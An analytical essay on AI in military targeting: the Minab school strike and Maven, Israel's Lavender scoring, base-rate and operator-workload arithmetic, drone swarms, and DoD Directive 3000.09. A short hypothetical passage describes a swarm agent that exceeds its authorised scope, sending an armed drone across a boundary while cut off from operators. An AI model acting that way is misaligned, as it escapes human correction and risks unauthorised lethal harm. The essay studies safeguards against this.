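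The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but that tool was not connected to the official target database, so the database still listed the site as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

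Maven then helped integrate the intelligence and prioritize the targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. All of them apparently relied on the same classification. As with the two reports of the phone call, people who repeat a conclusion from a single record add little evidence for it.

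The reviewers also had little time. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others. Albergotti wrote that the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that heavy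 dependence on AI was one of several contributing causes, according to a summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. The mistake seems to have begun with people and a badly connected database, and some of those who might have caught it assumed that the software was checking the data. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company may be right about what it had promised to supply, and the staff may still have believed that the software included this check. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

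Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is also unclear whether a language model ever processed the Minab record. By early July the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, according to Associated Press (2026). In October, sources told reporters that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Department said the investigation was continuing. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, at Minab and in one other strike.

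### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The error at Minab concerned a building, but the same problem arises on a much larger scale with Lavender, an Israeli system that scores individual people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. According to Progressive Hub, which republished part of the investigation, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI targeting. All six were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

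The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The data behind it included some civil defence workers, so the system would have treated their habits as signs of militancy. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. Early in the war, the army approved the use of these lists without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence. One source, quoted from the investigation by Longreads (2024), said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

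The Israeli army disputes this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the army confirmed intelligence officers use AI, but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In a statement to The Guardian, the army called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to predict whether somebody is a terrorist. The dispute is therefore about both what the software did and how seriously people reviewed its output.

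Checking all 37,000 people on the list at 20 seconds each would have taken officers about 206 hours, or under three eight-hour days for a team of ten. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 6,170 hours, or roughly 15 working days for a team of 50. An army at war could find 50 people if it considered the check important, so the length of the list does not by itself explain why the checks were so short.

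Checking a target's sex also removes few errors. It would catch a woman whom the software had wrongly marked, but most of the people wrongly marked are probably men who take no part in the fighting, such as a civil defence worker or a man who now uses a militant's old phone.

If "90% accurate" means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not. But the phrase could also mean that the system finds 90% of militants, or that 90% of all its classifications are right. Either figure can be very different from the share of the list that is correct.

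### Why an accurate classifier can produce a bad list

The difference depends on the base rate, the proportion of people screened who are combatants. In a hypothetical screening of 100,000 people, 1% are combatants, and the classifier finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers do not describe Lavender or any other real system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
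|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everybody else | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The classifier correctly classifies 98,910 people, or 98.9% of those screened. But only 900 of the 1,890 people it flags are combatants, which is about 48%. It wrongly flags a small share of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for every combatant, so false alarms outnumber true detections.

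If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of combatants the classifier finds and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are combatants is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same classifier and a base rate of 10%, that share rises to about 91%. To reach 90% at the original base rate of 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in a thousand. Software that performs well among men seen at a military camp may therefore produce a very bad list when an army applies it to a whole city.

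Human reviewers can correct such a list only if they have information that the classifier lacked. If they remove half of the 990 civilians and keep every combatant, the share of combatants rises from 48% to about 65%, but 495 civilians remain on the list. Reviewers who see only the score and the characteristics that produced it may remove hardly anyone.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. If the reports are accurate, officers who approved Lavender's mistaken targets made errors of commission, and the staff who waited for Maven to flag old intelligence made an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder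 to guard against because the screen shows nothing for a reviewer to question.

People sometimes do the opposite and reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

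This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to trust the software too much. The experiment can't establish that, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and did not train them. The participants were also ordinary adults, and no lives were at stake. Targeting officers have more expertise, but they work under time pressure and in a chain of command that may want the strike to go ahead.

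Evidence from military work is thinner. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine did the thinking. The Decoder reports this as his judgement, and he offers no measurement. It would be more useful to measure how often officers reject targets the software proposes, particularly when testers have planted known errors among them. If officers approved the planted errors as readily as the sound targets, their review would not be making the target list more accurate.

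Language models may make the problem worse, since they write equally fluent prose whether the evidence is strong or weak. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a blurred vehicle can at least examine the vehicle in the image, but an analyst who reads a paragraph calling it a missile launcher has much less to examine.

### The case that these tools protect civilians

Supporters argue that the older method was slow and error-prone. Without Maven, Probasco writes, soldiers gather data, match weapons to targets and obtain permission by hand, and could make mistakes at every stage. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Software that assembles the data could leave them far more time for analysis, such as checking whether a building is still a barracks.

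Minab is one of the better arguments for this view. Albergotti contends that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Reviewers could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but they usually do so after noticing an anomaly, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to suspect one. An automatic check of every target would not depend on a reviewer's suspicion. Some targeting experts propose comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. Lawfare likewise blames how the Department selects targets, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

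The argument is plausible, and its supporters are right that removing AI from targeting would not have corrected the database. But it is about what the software could do if somebody set it to look for reasons not to strike. Palantir built tools for that purpose only after the school was hit, and no public evidence yet shows how well they work.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since. The figures cover object recognition, so they are weak evidence of how well a language model would find a contradiction between two documents. But they show that faster detection can come with more mistakes, and that analysts need to keep checking the software's labels.

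The benefit to civilians depends largely on how commanders use the time that software saves. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from an hour to six minutes, a commander can give analysts the other 54 minutes to look for civilians, or can ask for ten times as many targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The opening of the Iran war fits his description. The Department had software that could prepare targets faster than ever, but its staff still ran short of time to check them.

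## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

An autonomous weapon strikes without a person giving the final order, whereas an officer using a software-generated target list still has to order the strike. Manufacturers tend to automate weapons one function at a time, so whether a drone counts as autonomous depends on which functions its software performs.

### The functions people delegate

Navigation brings the drone to the right area. Search means flying over that area and pointing the camera, which determines what the drone's software can detect. Identification attaches a label such as "tank" to a shape in the image, usually with a confidence score. Target selection picks one object to attack. Release fires the weapon or, on a one-way attack drone, starts the final dive.

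A navigation error often just wastes the drone, unless other software then attacks whatever is at the wrong location. An error in selection or release can directly kill the wrong person. Identification is harder to classify. If a commander orders drones to attack any tank in a certain area, labeling an object a tank nearly determines that it will be attacked. The manufacturer's claim that a person chose the type of target and a critic's claim that software chose the tank would both be true.

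Companies' descriptions of their products often leave unclear whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) quotes two manufacturers that did well in a US competition for cheap drones. Neros says its drone can fly itself to "an operator-selected target" when the enemy blocks communications, which means a person chooses the target. Perennial Autonomy says its systems delivered "precise, autonomous engagement when it counted", which could mean anything from steering in the last seconds to choosing the target. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

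### From a commander's order to a strike

The commander of a swarm states an aim, and software works out what each drone should do. For example, a commander with six armed drones might order, "Stop the tanks before they reach the bridge, and keep clear of the village."

A language model can turn a commander's one-sentence order into tasks for other software: search the road between two coordinates, look for tanks, finish within twenty minutes, and attack nothing within 500 metres of the village. In this example the commander never mentioned 500 metres, so either the model supplied that number or an engineer had set it as a default. A careful design would therefore show the tasks on a map and wait for the commander to confirm them.

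Allocation software then divides the tasks among the drones. For example, two drones might be assigned to two tanks. Drone A is 2 minutes from the first tank and 3 minutes from the second, while drone B is 3 minutes from the first and 9 minutes from the second. If the software sends A to the nearer tank, B must fly for 9 minutes to reach the other. If it sends A to the second tank and B to the first, both arrive in 3 minutes, before either tank has had much warning.

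A computer can compare every way of assigning six drones to six targets, one drone per target, because there are only 720. With twenty of each, there are more than two billion billion, so larger swarms need a shortcut. One is an auction, in which each drone's computer calculates the drone's flight time to a target and submits it as a bid, and the lowest bid wins the task. An auction can run without a central computer. The Department wants decentralised control of this general kind so that the loss of one drone does not stop the rest, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

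Assigning drones to targets is just a scheduling problem as long as someone has already chosen the targets. If six drones meet nine tanks, the program that assigns the drones also determines which three tanks escape. If the vision software has mistaken a tractor for one of the nine tanks, the program may determine whether the tractor's driver lives.

During the engagement, each drone flies to its target while vision software tracks the target until impact. If the enemy shoots one drone down, the others can reallocate the targets, perhaps several minutes after the commander confirmed the plan.

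In this example the language model works only at the start. It does not process camera images, pick individual tanks or send the release command. A supplier whose usage policy forbids target selection can therefore describe the model as an interface, like a radio operator who passes on an order, and call the use permitted. That description is reasonable if the model can output only commands from a fixed list, the commander confirms them, and separate software blocks anything outside the approved area.

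It becomes less convincing when the order is vague. In January 2026 the Department's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, launched a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into "machine execution" (Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026)). One sample order in the guidance for entrants tells vehicles to wait for further instructions unless "a threat crosses Line Bravo" (Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026)). A person or a model has to turn "threat" into a description that a sensor can match. If a model writes "any vehicle" instead of "armoured vehicle with a gun", a family car counts as a threat. A model that defines the class of targets has therefore done part of the selection, even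 though it never picks an individual target.

Breaking Defense adds that the software may have to adapt its plan as new information arrives, without requesting new orders. A supplier would then need to know whether its model handles only the first translation or the later changes too.

### Why jamming puts guidance on board

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that carries video to the operator and steering commands back. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the commands. If the jammer is 100 metres away, the noise is 10,000 times as strong. Radios can resist some jamming by switching frequencies, but the link tends to be worst near a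 defended target, where the operator needs it most.

Ukrainian forces have responded by having the operator choose a target while the link still works and letting the drone's computer finish the approach. UNITED24 Media, relaying a report by Forces News, describes software that locks on to a vehicle or person and steers the drone over the final several hundred metres. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 400 metres in 20 seconds, so the operator's decision would be only 20 seconds old at impact. A child could still run into the road in that time, but a human pilot with a jammed link couldn't have turned the drone away either.

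According to Trench Art, short-range attack drones began getting this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry, cited by Euromaidan Press (2026), also describes drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. A drone with both functions can fly much further without a link. If it loses contact 40 kilometres from its target and flies at 30 metres per second, it flies without contact for about 22 minutes, which is long enough for a targeted truck to leave and another to park in its place.

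The software can also lose its lock when the target passes behind trees or smoke. If it then locks on to the most similar object in view, it may have selected a new target even though nobody delegated that choice to it. A designer can prevent this by making the drone abort after it loses its lock, but more attacks will then fail.

Full autonomy appears to be uncommon. KSE Institute (2026), a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, finds that AI in the Ukrainian defence market is still mainly human-in-the-loop. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that systems may run without direct human control but "typically" do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Exceptions are possible, but outsiders would struggle to confirm one. Video of a strike's last seconds looks the same whether an operator marked the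 target or the software found it, so an investigator would need the drone's records or an honest account from its crew. A commander trying to impress an enemy, or a company trying to impress a buyer, also has a reason to call a strike autonomous when only the final approach was.

Users also disagree about how well the guidance works. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone operator whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told the same outlet that Russia got better results by connecting drones to their operators with fibre-optic cable. Jammers cannot block a signal sent through a cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. Jamming is a strong reason to use on-board guidance, but cable is an alternative, at least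 over distances it can cover.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Even with a perfect link, an operator has limited time. Suppose each drone sends a request for a decision every *T* seconds, on average, and the operator needs *t* seconds to judge each one. The largest number of drones that one person can supervise is then

*N* = *T* / *t*

If each drone sends a request every 10 minutes and the operator takes 30 seconds to judge each one, *N* is 600 / 30, or 20 drones. With 50 drones, a request arrives every 12 seconds. After 10 minutes, the operator has judged 20 of the 50 requests, and a new one must wait about 15 minutes behind the other 30. To keep up, the operator would have to judge each request in 12 seconds, less than the 20 seconds Israeli officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target.

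Twenty is also too optimistic, because it assumes requests arrive evenly and the operator never pauses. If requests arrive at random, some will come while the operator is busy. The average wait is then *tu* / 2(1 − *u*), a standard result from queueing theory, where *u* is the share of the operator's time that requests take up.

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before the operator starts on a request |
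|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 50 | 250% | Grows by about 15 minutes every 10 minutes |

A coordinated attack strains the operator more than requests arriving at random, because the drones are meant to reach their targets together. If 20 drones send their requests at the same moment, the operator answers the last one 10 minutes later. No operator can approve 20 simultaneous strikes one by one at the moment of attack, so the operator has to approve them earlier or cover several strikes with a single approval.

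The Department could add operators. Three could handle 50 drones if each request took 30 seconds, and an operator would still make each decision. But armed forces want swarms partly because they hope to need fewer operators.

Most of the other remedies move control earlier. Engineers can make drones send a request only when the confidence score falls below a threshold. If that removes 60% of the requests, each drone sends one every 25 minutes and one operator can supervise 50 drones. But whoever set the threshold has decided those 60% of cases before take-off. A commander can approve a type of target for a certain area and period, which replaces many small decisions with one large one based on older information. Designers can also cut the time per request by simplifying the display, but they then decide beforehand which facts the operator will see.

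Another option is to let a drone attack unless the operator objects in time. With 50 drones, the operator in our example could review at most 40% of the attacks. The rest would go ahead without review because someone had set the default to attack rather than wait.

Operators also need to know when they have lost control. The guidance for the Department's contest requires software that keeps working when connections break and shows operators realistically what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* imagines three uncrewed vessels. One falls silent, another relays word that it has engaged the target, and the watch officer replies with orders to keep watching and assess the damage. A stop button on that officer's screen would have worked only if the silent vessel could receive the signal.

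### The American programmes

The Department has been trying since 2023 to field autonomous drones in large numbers, and its Replicator initiative set out to deliver thousands by August 2025. Replicator missed a key goal that month, according to Defense One (2026). Two months later the Department had still given no update on its status, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon's DOGE Unit to Revamp Military Drone Program* (2025). Sources told The Wall Street Journal that software in field exercises often failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles, according to a summary in Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025). A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications.

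The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over the work in 2025 under US Special Operations Command. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hegseth placed the group and most other drone programmes, including swarming software, under one new office. The budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms. According to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, an official said in October that a new task force within Special Operations Command would absorb the group. The article adds that Congress had not yet approved the money.

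The task force is meant to help prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can establish the command under existing authority and notify Congress, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need a statute.

Swarm Forge, the Department's competition for new ways of fighting with AI, held a live-fire test in Florida on 8 January 2026. A lead drone guided three armed drones into three inflatable tanks, which exploded almost simultaneously. Accounts differ on who or what chose the tanks. The narrator of the Department's video said that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the coordinating software, told Breaking Defense that one operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A defence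 official confirmed that there was a single operator but did not specify whether or how the test used AI (DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026)). Auterion's account is the most specific and fits the arithmetic above, since one person can command simultaneous strikes by choosing the targets beforehand. If the narrator's account is right, the test came much closer to using an autonomous weapon.

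The Department's later call for entrants also leaves unclear whether a person must approve each strike. DefenseScoop reports that the Department asked for at least four drones working together, "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions such as finding and attacking targets, and "minimal operator intervention", all under "meaningful human command". These demands are compatible if command means only setting limits in advance. The Department also asked for "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission, so a strike might rely on a threshold that nobody had tested.

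### Which AI companies joined the contest

The voice-command contest has attracted more attention because developers of general-purpose models took part. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI took part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. OpenAI's contribution excluded operating the swarm, integrating weapons and selecting targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. Reuters could not verify the report about SpaceX and xAI, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

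Anthropic also submitted a proposal while negotiating limits on use with the Department, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal would be consistent with Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons if it limited the model to translating orders or left the choice of targets to people. Google withdrew on 11 February after its entry had advanced in the contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) says that the decision followed an internal ethics review, and its reporters saw records that refer to the review.

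All four accounts come from Bloomberg, so the outlets that repeated them do not add independent confirmation. The Google account has the best support because it rests partly on documents. The accounts about Anthropic and Musk's companies rely on anonymous sources. Taking part in a contest also does not show that a company's model ever controlled a drone.

The contest was supposed to last six months but was still running in late 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators were testing each entry live and judging whether it reduced the operator's workload. The Department plans to publish the results when the contest ends. They would be more useful if they also showed how often the software misread an order, because trusting a wrong translation also reduces an operator's workload.

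### Whether frontier models are reliable enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the company's models power fully autonomous weapons, explaining in February 2026 that "frontier AI systems", the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, quotes a person close to the company as saying that these models behave unpredictably in new situations, which in a weapon could cause friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation. The same person called this a judgement about product safety, not an accusation that the Department planned such a use. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

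Several defence officials seem to share part of the concern. They told Bloomberg, according to The Decoder, that generative AI should only translate commands and not control how drones behave. Hegseth's strategy, however, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War), where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. This argument has some force in a war, where people can also die because a weapon arrives late, but the strategy gives no estimate of either risk.

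Field tests support caution about autonomy in general more than they support Amodei's claim about frontier models, because the failures in the Replicator exercises and the trouble with moving vehicles in Ukraine seem to have involved specialised software. The Florida test went well, but three hits on inflatable tanks are weak evidence of reliability. Drones that missed 63% of the time would still hit three times in a row in about one test out of twenty.

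To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks a wrong target less than once in a thousand engagements, testers would need about 3,000 trials without such an error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and the warning from Anthropic's side was about new situations. Frequent updates make this harder because each new version would need its own trials. If the Department applied its 30-day target for fielding new models to those used in weapons, testers would have to run 100 trials a day. The Department's independent testing office has shrunk from 126 civilian jobs to 30. It now watches 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track buying route, according to a government audit cited by Military Times.

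Researchers can use wargames in which a language model plays a government in a simulated crisis to learn whether the model tends to escalate. The results are relevant to the warning about escalation if a model were to direct a whole force, but they do not show whether software can reliably tell a tank from a tractor.

One danger in a swarm is that an agent may pursue the aim of an order while exceeding its authorised scope. Suppose an agent is ordered to watch a bridge and loses its camera drone. It might send an armed drone across a boundary to get a better view. That would serve the order, but nobody authorised it, and if the link is down, no operator can correct it. A boundary enforced by separate software that the agent cannot change would stop the drone whatever the agent planned, and a lock on the weapon could work in the same way. These safeguards help prevent boundary crossings and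 unauthorised firing, but they do not prevent an attack on a mistaken target inside the permitted area.

Defenders of the Department's position can reply that specialised vision software, not a language model, does the targeting, and that engineers can train and test this software for a narrow task. This is largely true of present weapons. The on-board guidance in Ukraine relies on computer vision, and most of the 25 companies that Jamison lists for Swarm Forge's June event specialise in drones, autonomy or defence. Jamison's list does not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI.

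The reply limits what Amodei's claim can establish, since evidence about frontier models is of little use in judging a weapon that doesn't contain one. It also suggests that Anthropic's exclusion would deprive the Department of little today. It does not show that specialised software is reliable enough, and the Replicator exercises gave clear reason to doubt that it is. The division of labour may not last either. The Decoder reports that the later phases of the voice-command contest extend to acquiring targets and eventually engaging them. If a supplier agreed to a voice interface in the first phase, the same interface could be used to command an armed swarm in the last. The model would not have to change, because engineers can add the new functions in the software that receives its output.

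## How armed forces limit their own uses

In the United States, who must approve a weapon depends partly on whether the weapon or its operator chooses the target. The Department of Defense sets out the approval procedure in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the revision the first major update.

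The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, sets out how officials approve autonomous weapons and exempts some of them from senior approval. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike, although many people believe it does one or the other. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision clarified the procedure without adding major new limits.

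The Department's public statements may encourage the second belief. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) treats "meaningful human control" as the American standard, although the directive never uses the phrase.

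### Definitions and testing duties

The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator sends a missile against a particular column of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sets it to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, even if the same column is the only one there. A weapon can be autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it.

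The directive does not cover mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems.

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to be tested, however the Department buys it. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The interface must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, which would be difficult for a weapon that relied on a large language model.

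The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and adds that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never attacking. Officials have to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon ordinarily needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify that people can exercise judgment over the weapon's use, that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

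In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials need results instead of plans. Testers must have shown how the weapon performs and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Training and monitoring must be in place, and lawyers must have finished their review. If the officials refuse, the Department may not field the weapon. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved.

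Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Swarm Forge live-fire test in Florida would not have needed approval for fielding even if the lead drone had chosen the tanks.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks. They also cover supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The exempt autonomous weapons may target only equipment, not people. They still need testing and legal review, and commanders may not use them in other ways without senior approval.

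Any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it. But the waiver clause covers only the senior reviews. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality also appear in other parts of the directive, so they remain in force.

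Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, developers had designed their weapons to fit an exemption, or the reviews were secret.

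### Four systems under the directive

| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | No, it is not a weapon system | No |
| Target-nomination tool | Not as separate software; yes if it is part of a weapon system | No, if an operator selects the targets |
| Ship's defensive gun | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | No, if it only defends the crewed ship against incoming weapons |
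| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

A summariser that changes "the boys" to "fighters", as in the intercepted call described earlier, can contribute to a wrongful strike without coming under the directive. The Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI still apply to it. They call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. These requirements are hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

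The target-nomination tool is harder to classify, because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Department's military dictionary. Software that only produces a list for staff to read appears to fall outside that definition. If engineers build the same software into a weapon's fire control, it can become part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a class that includes systems that cue possible targets to an operator. It would then need the directive's tests, but not senior review. If the software sends its choices directly to the weapon without an operator selecting among them, the two together are an autonomous weapon and need both senior reviews.

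For a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive requires an operator to select the target but sets no minimum time, so a twenty-second check could satisfy the definition. Reviewers of a weapon could object that its display leaves the operator too little room for judgment, but they would not review a target list produced separately from the weapon.

The ship's gun selects and fires at missiles by itself while a sailor supervises and can stop it. It is exempt because missiles are materiel, the attack leaves little time to respond, and the gun defends a ship with people aboard. The gun would lose the exemption if the navy used it against vehicles on shore or removed the sailor's means of stopping it.

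A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If its commander specifies only a type of radar, the munition selects the individual radar, so it needs both approvals. The munition is semi-autonomous if an operator marks one radar and the software controls the dive. The same hardware can support both uses, so the classification depends on how the Department intends to use it. A munition with an autonomous mode needs review if the Department plans to use that mode, even if operators will usually choose the targets themselves.

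### Legal review when the software keeps changing

Lawyers also have to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom has joined the protocol, and although the United States has not, its own policy requires legal reviews. The directive extends those reviews to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

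Lawyers who review a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. One review of a rifle can remain valid for decades. For a loitering munition, the lawyers have to rely on tests of what its software recognises, and those results may not hold for the next version of the software.

In a hypothetical test, engineers test the munition's vision software on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, including 20 ambulances. The old version mislabels 40 vehicles but no ambulances. The new version mislabels only 20, but five of them are ambulances that it labels as military trucks. Overall accuracy has risen from 96% to 98%, yet the munition may now attack a quarter of the ambulances it encounters. The law of war specially protects ambulances, so this update needs a new legal review.

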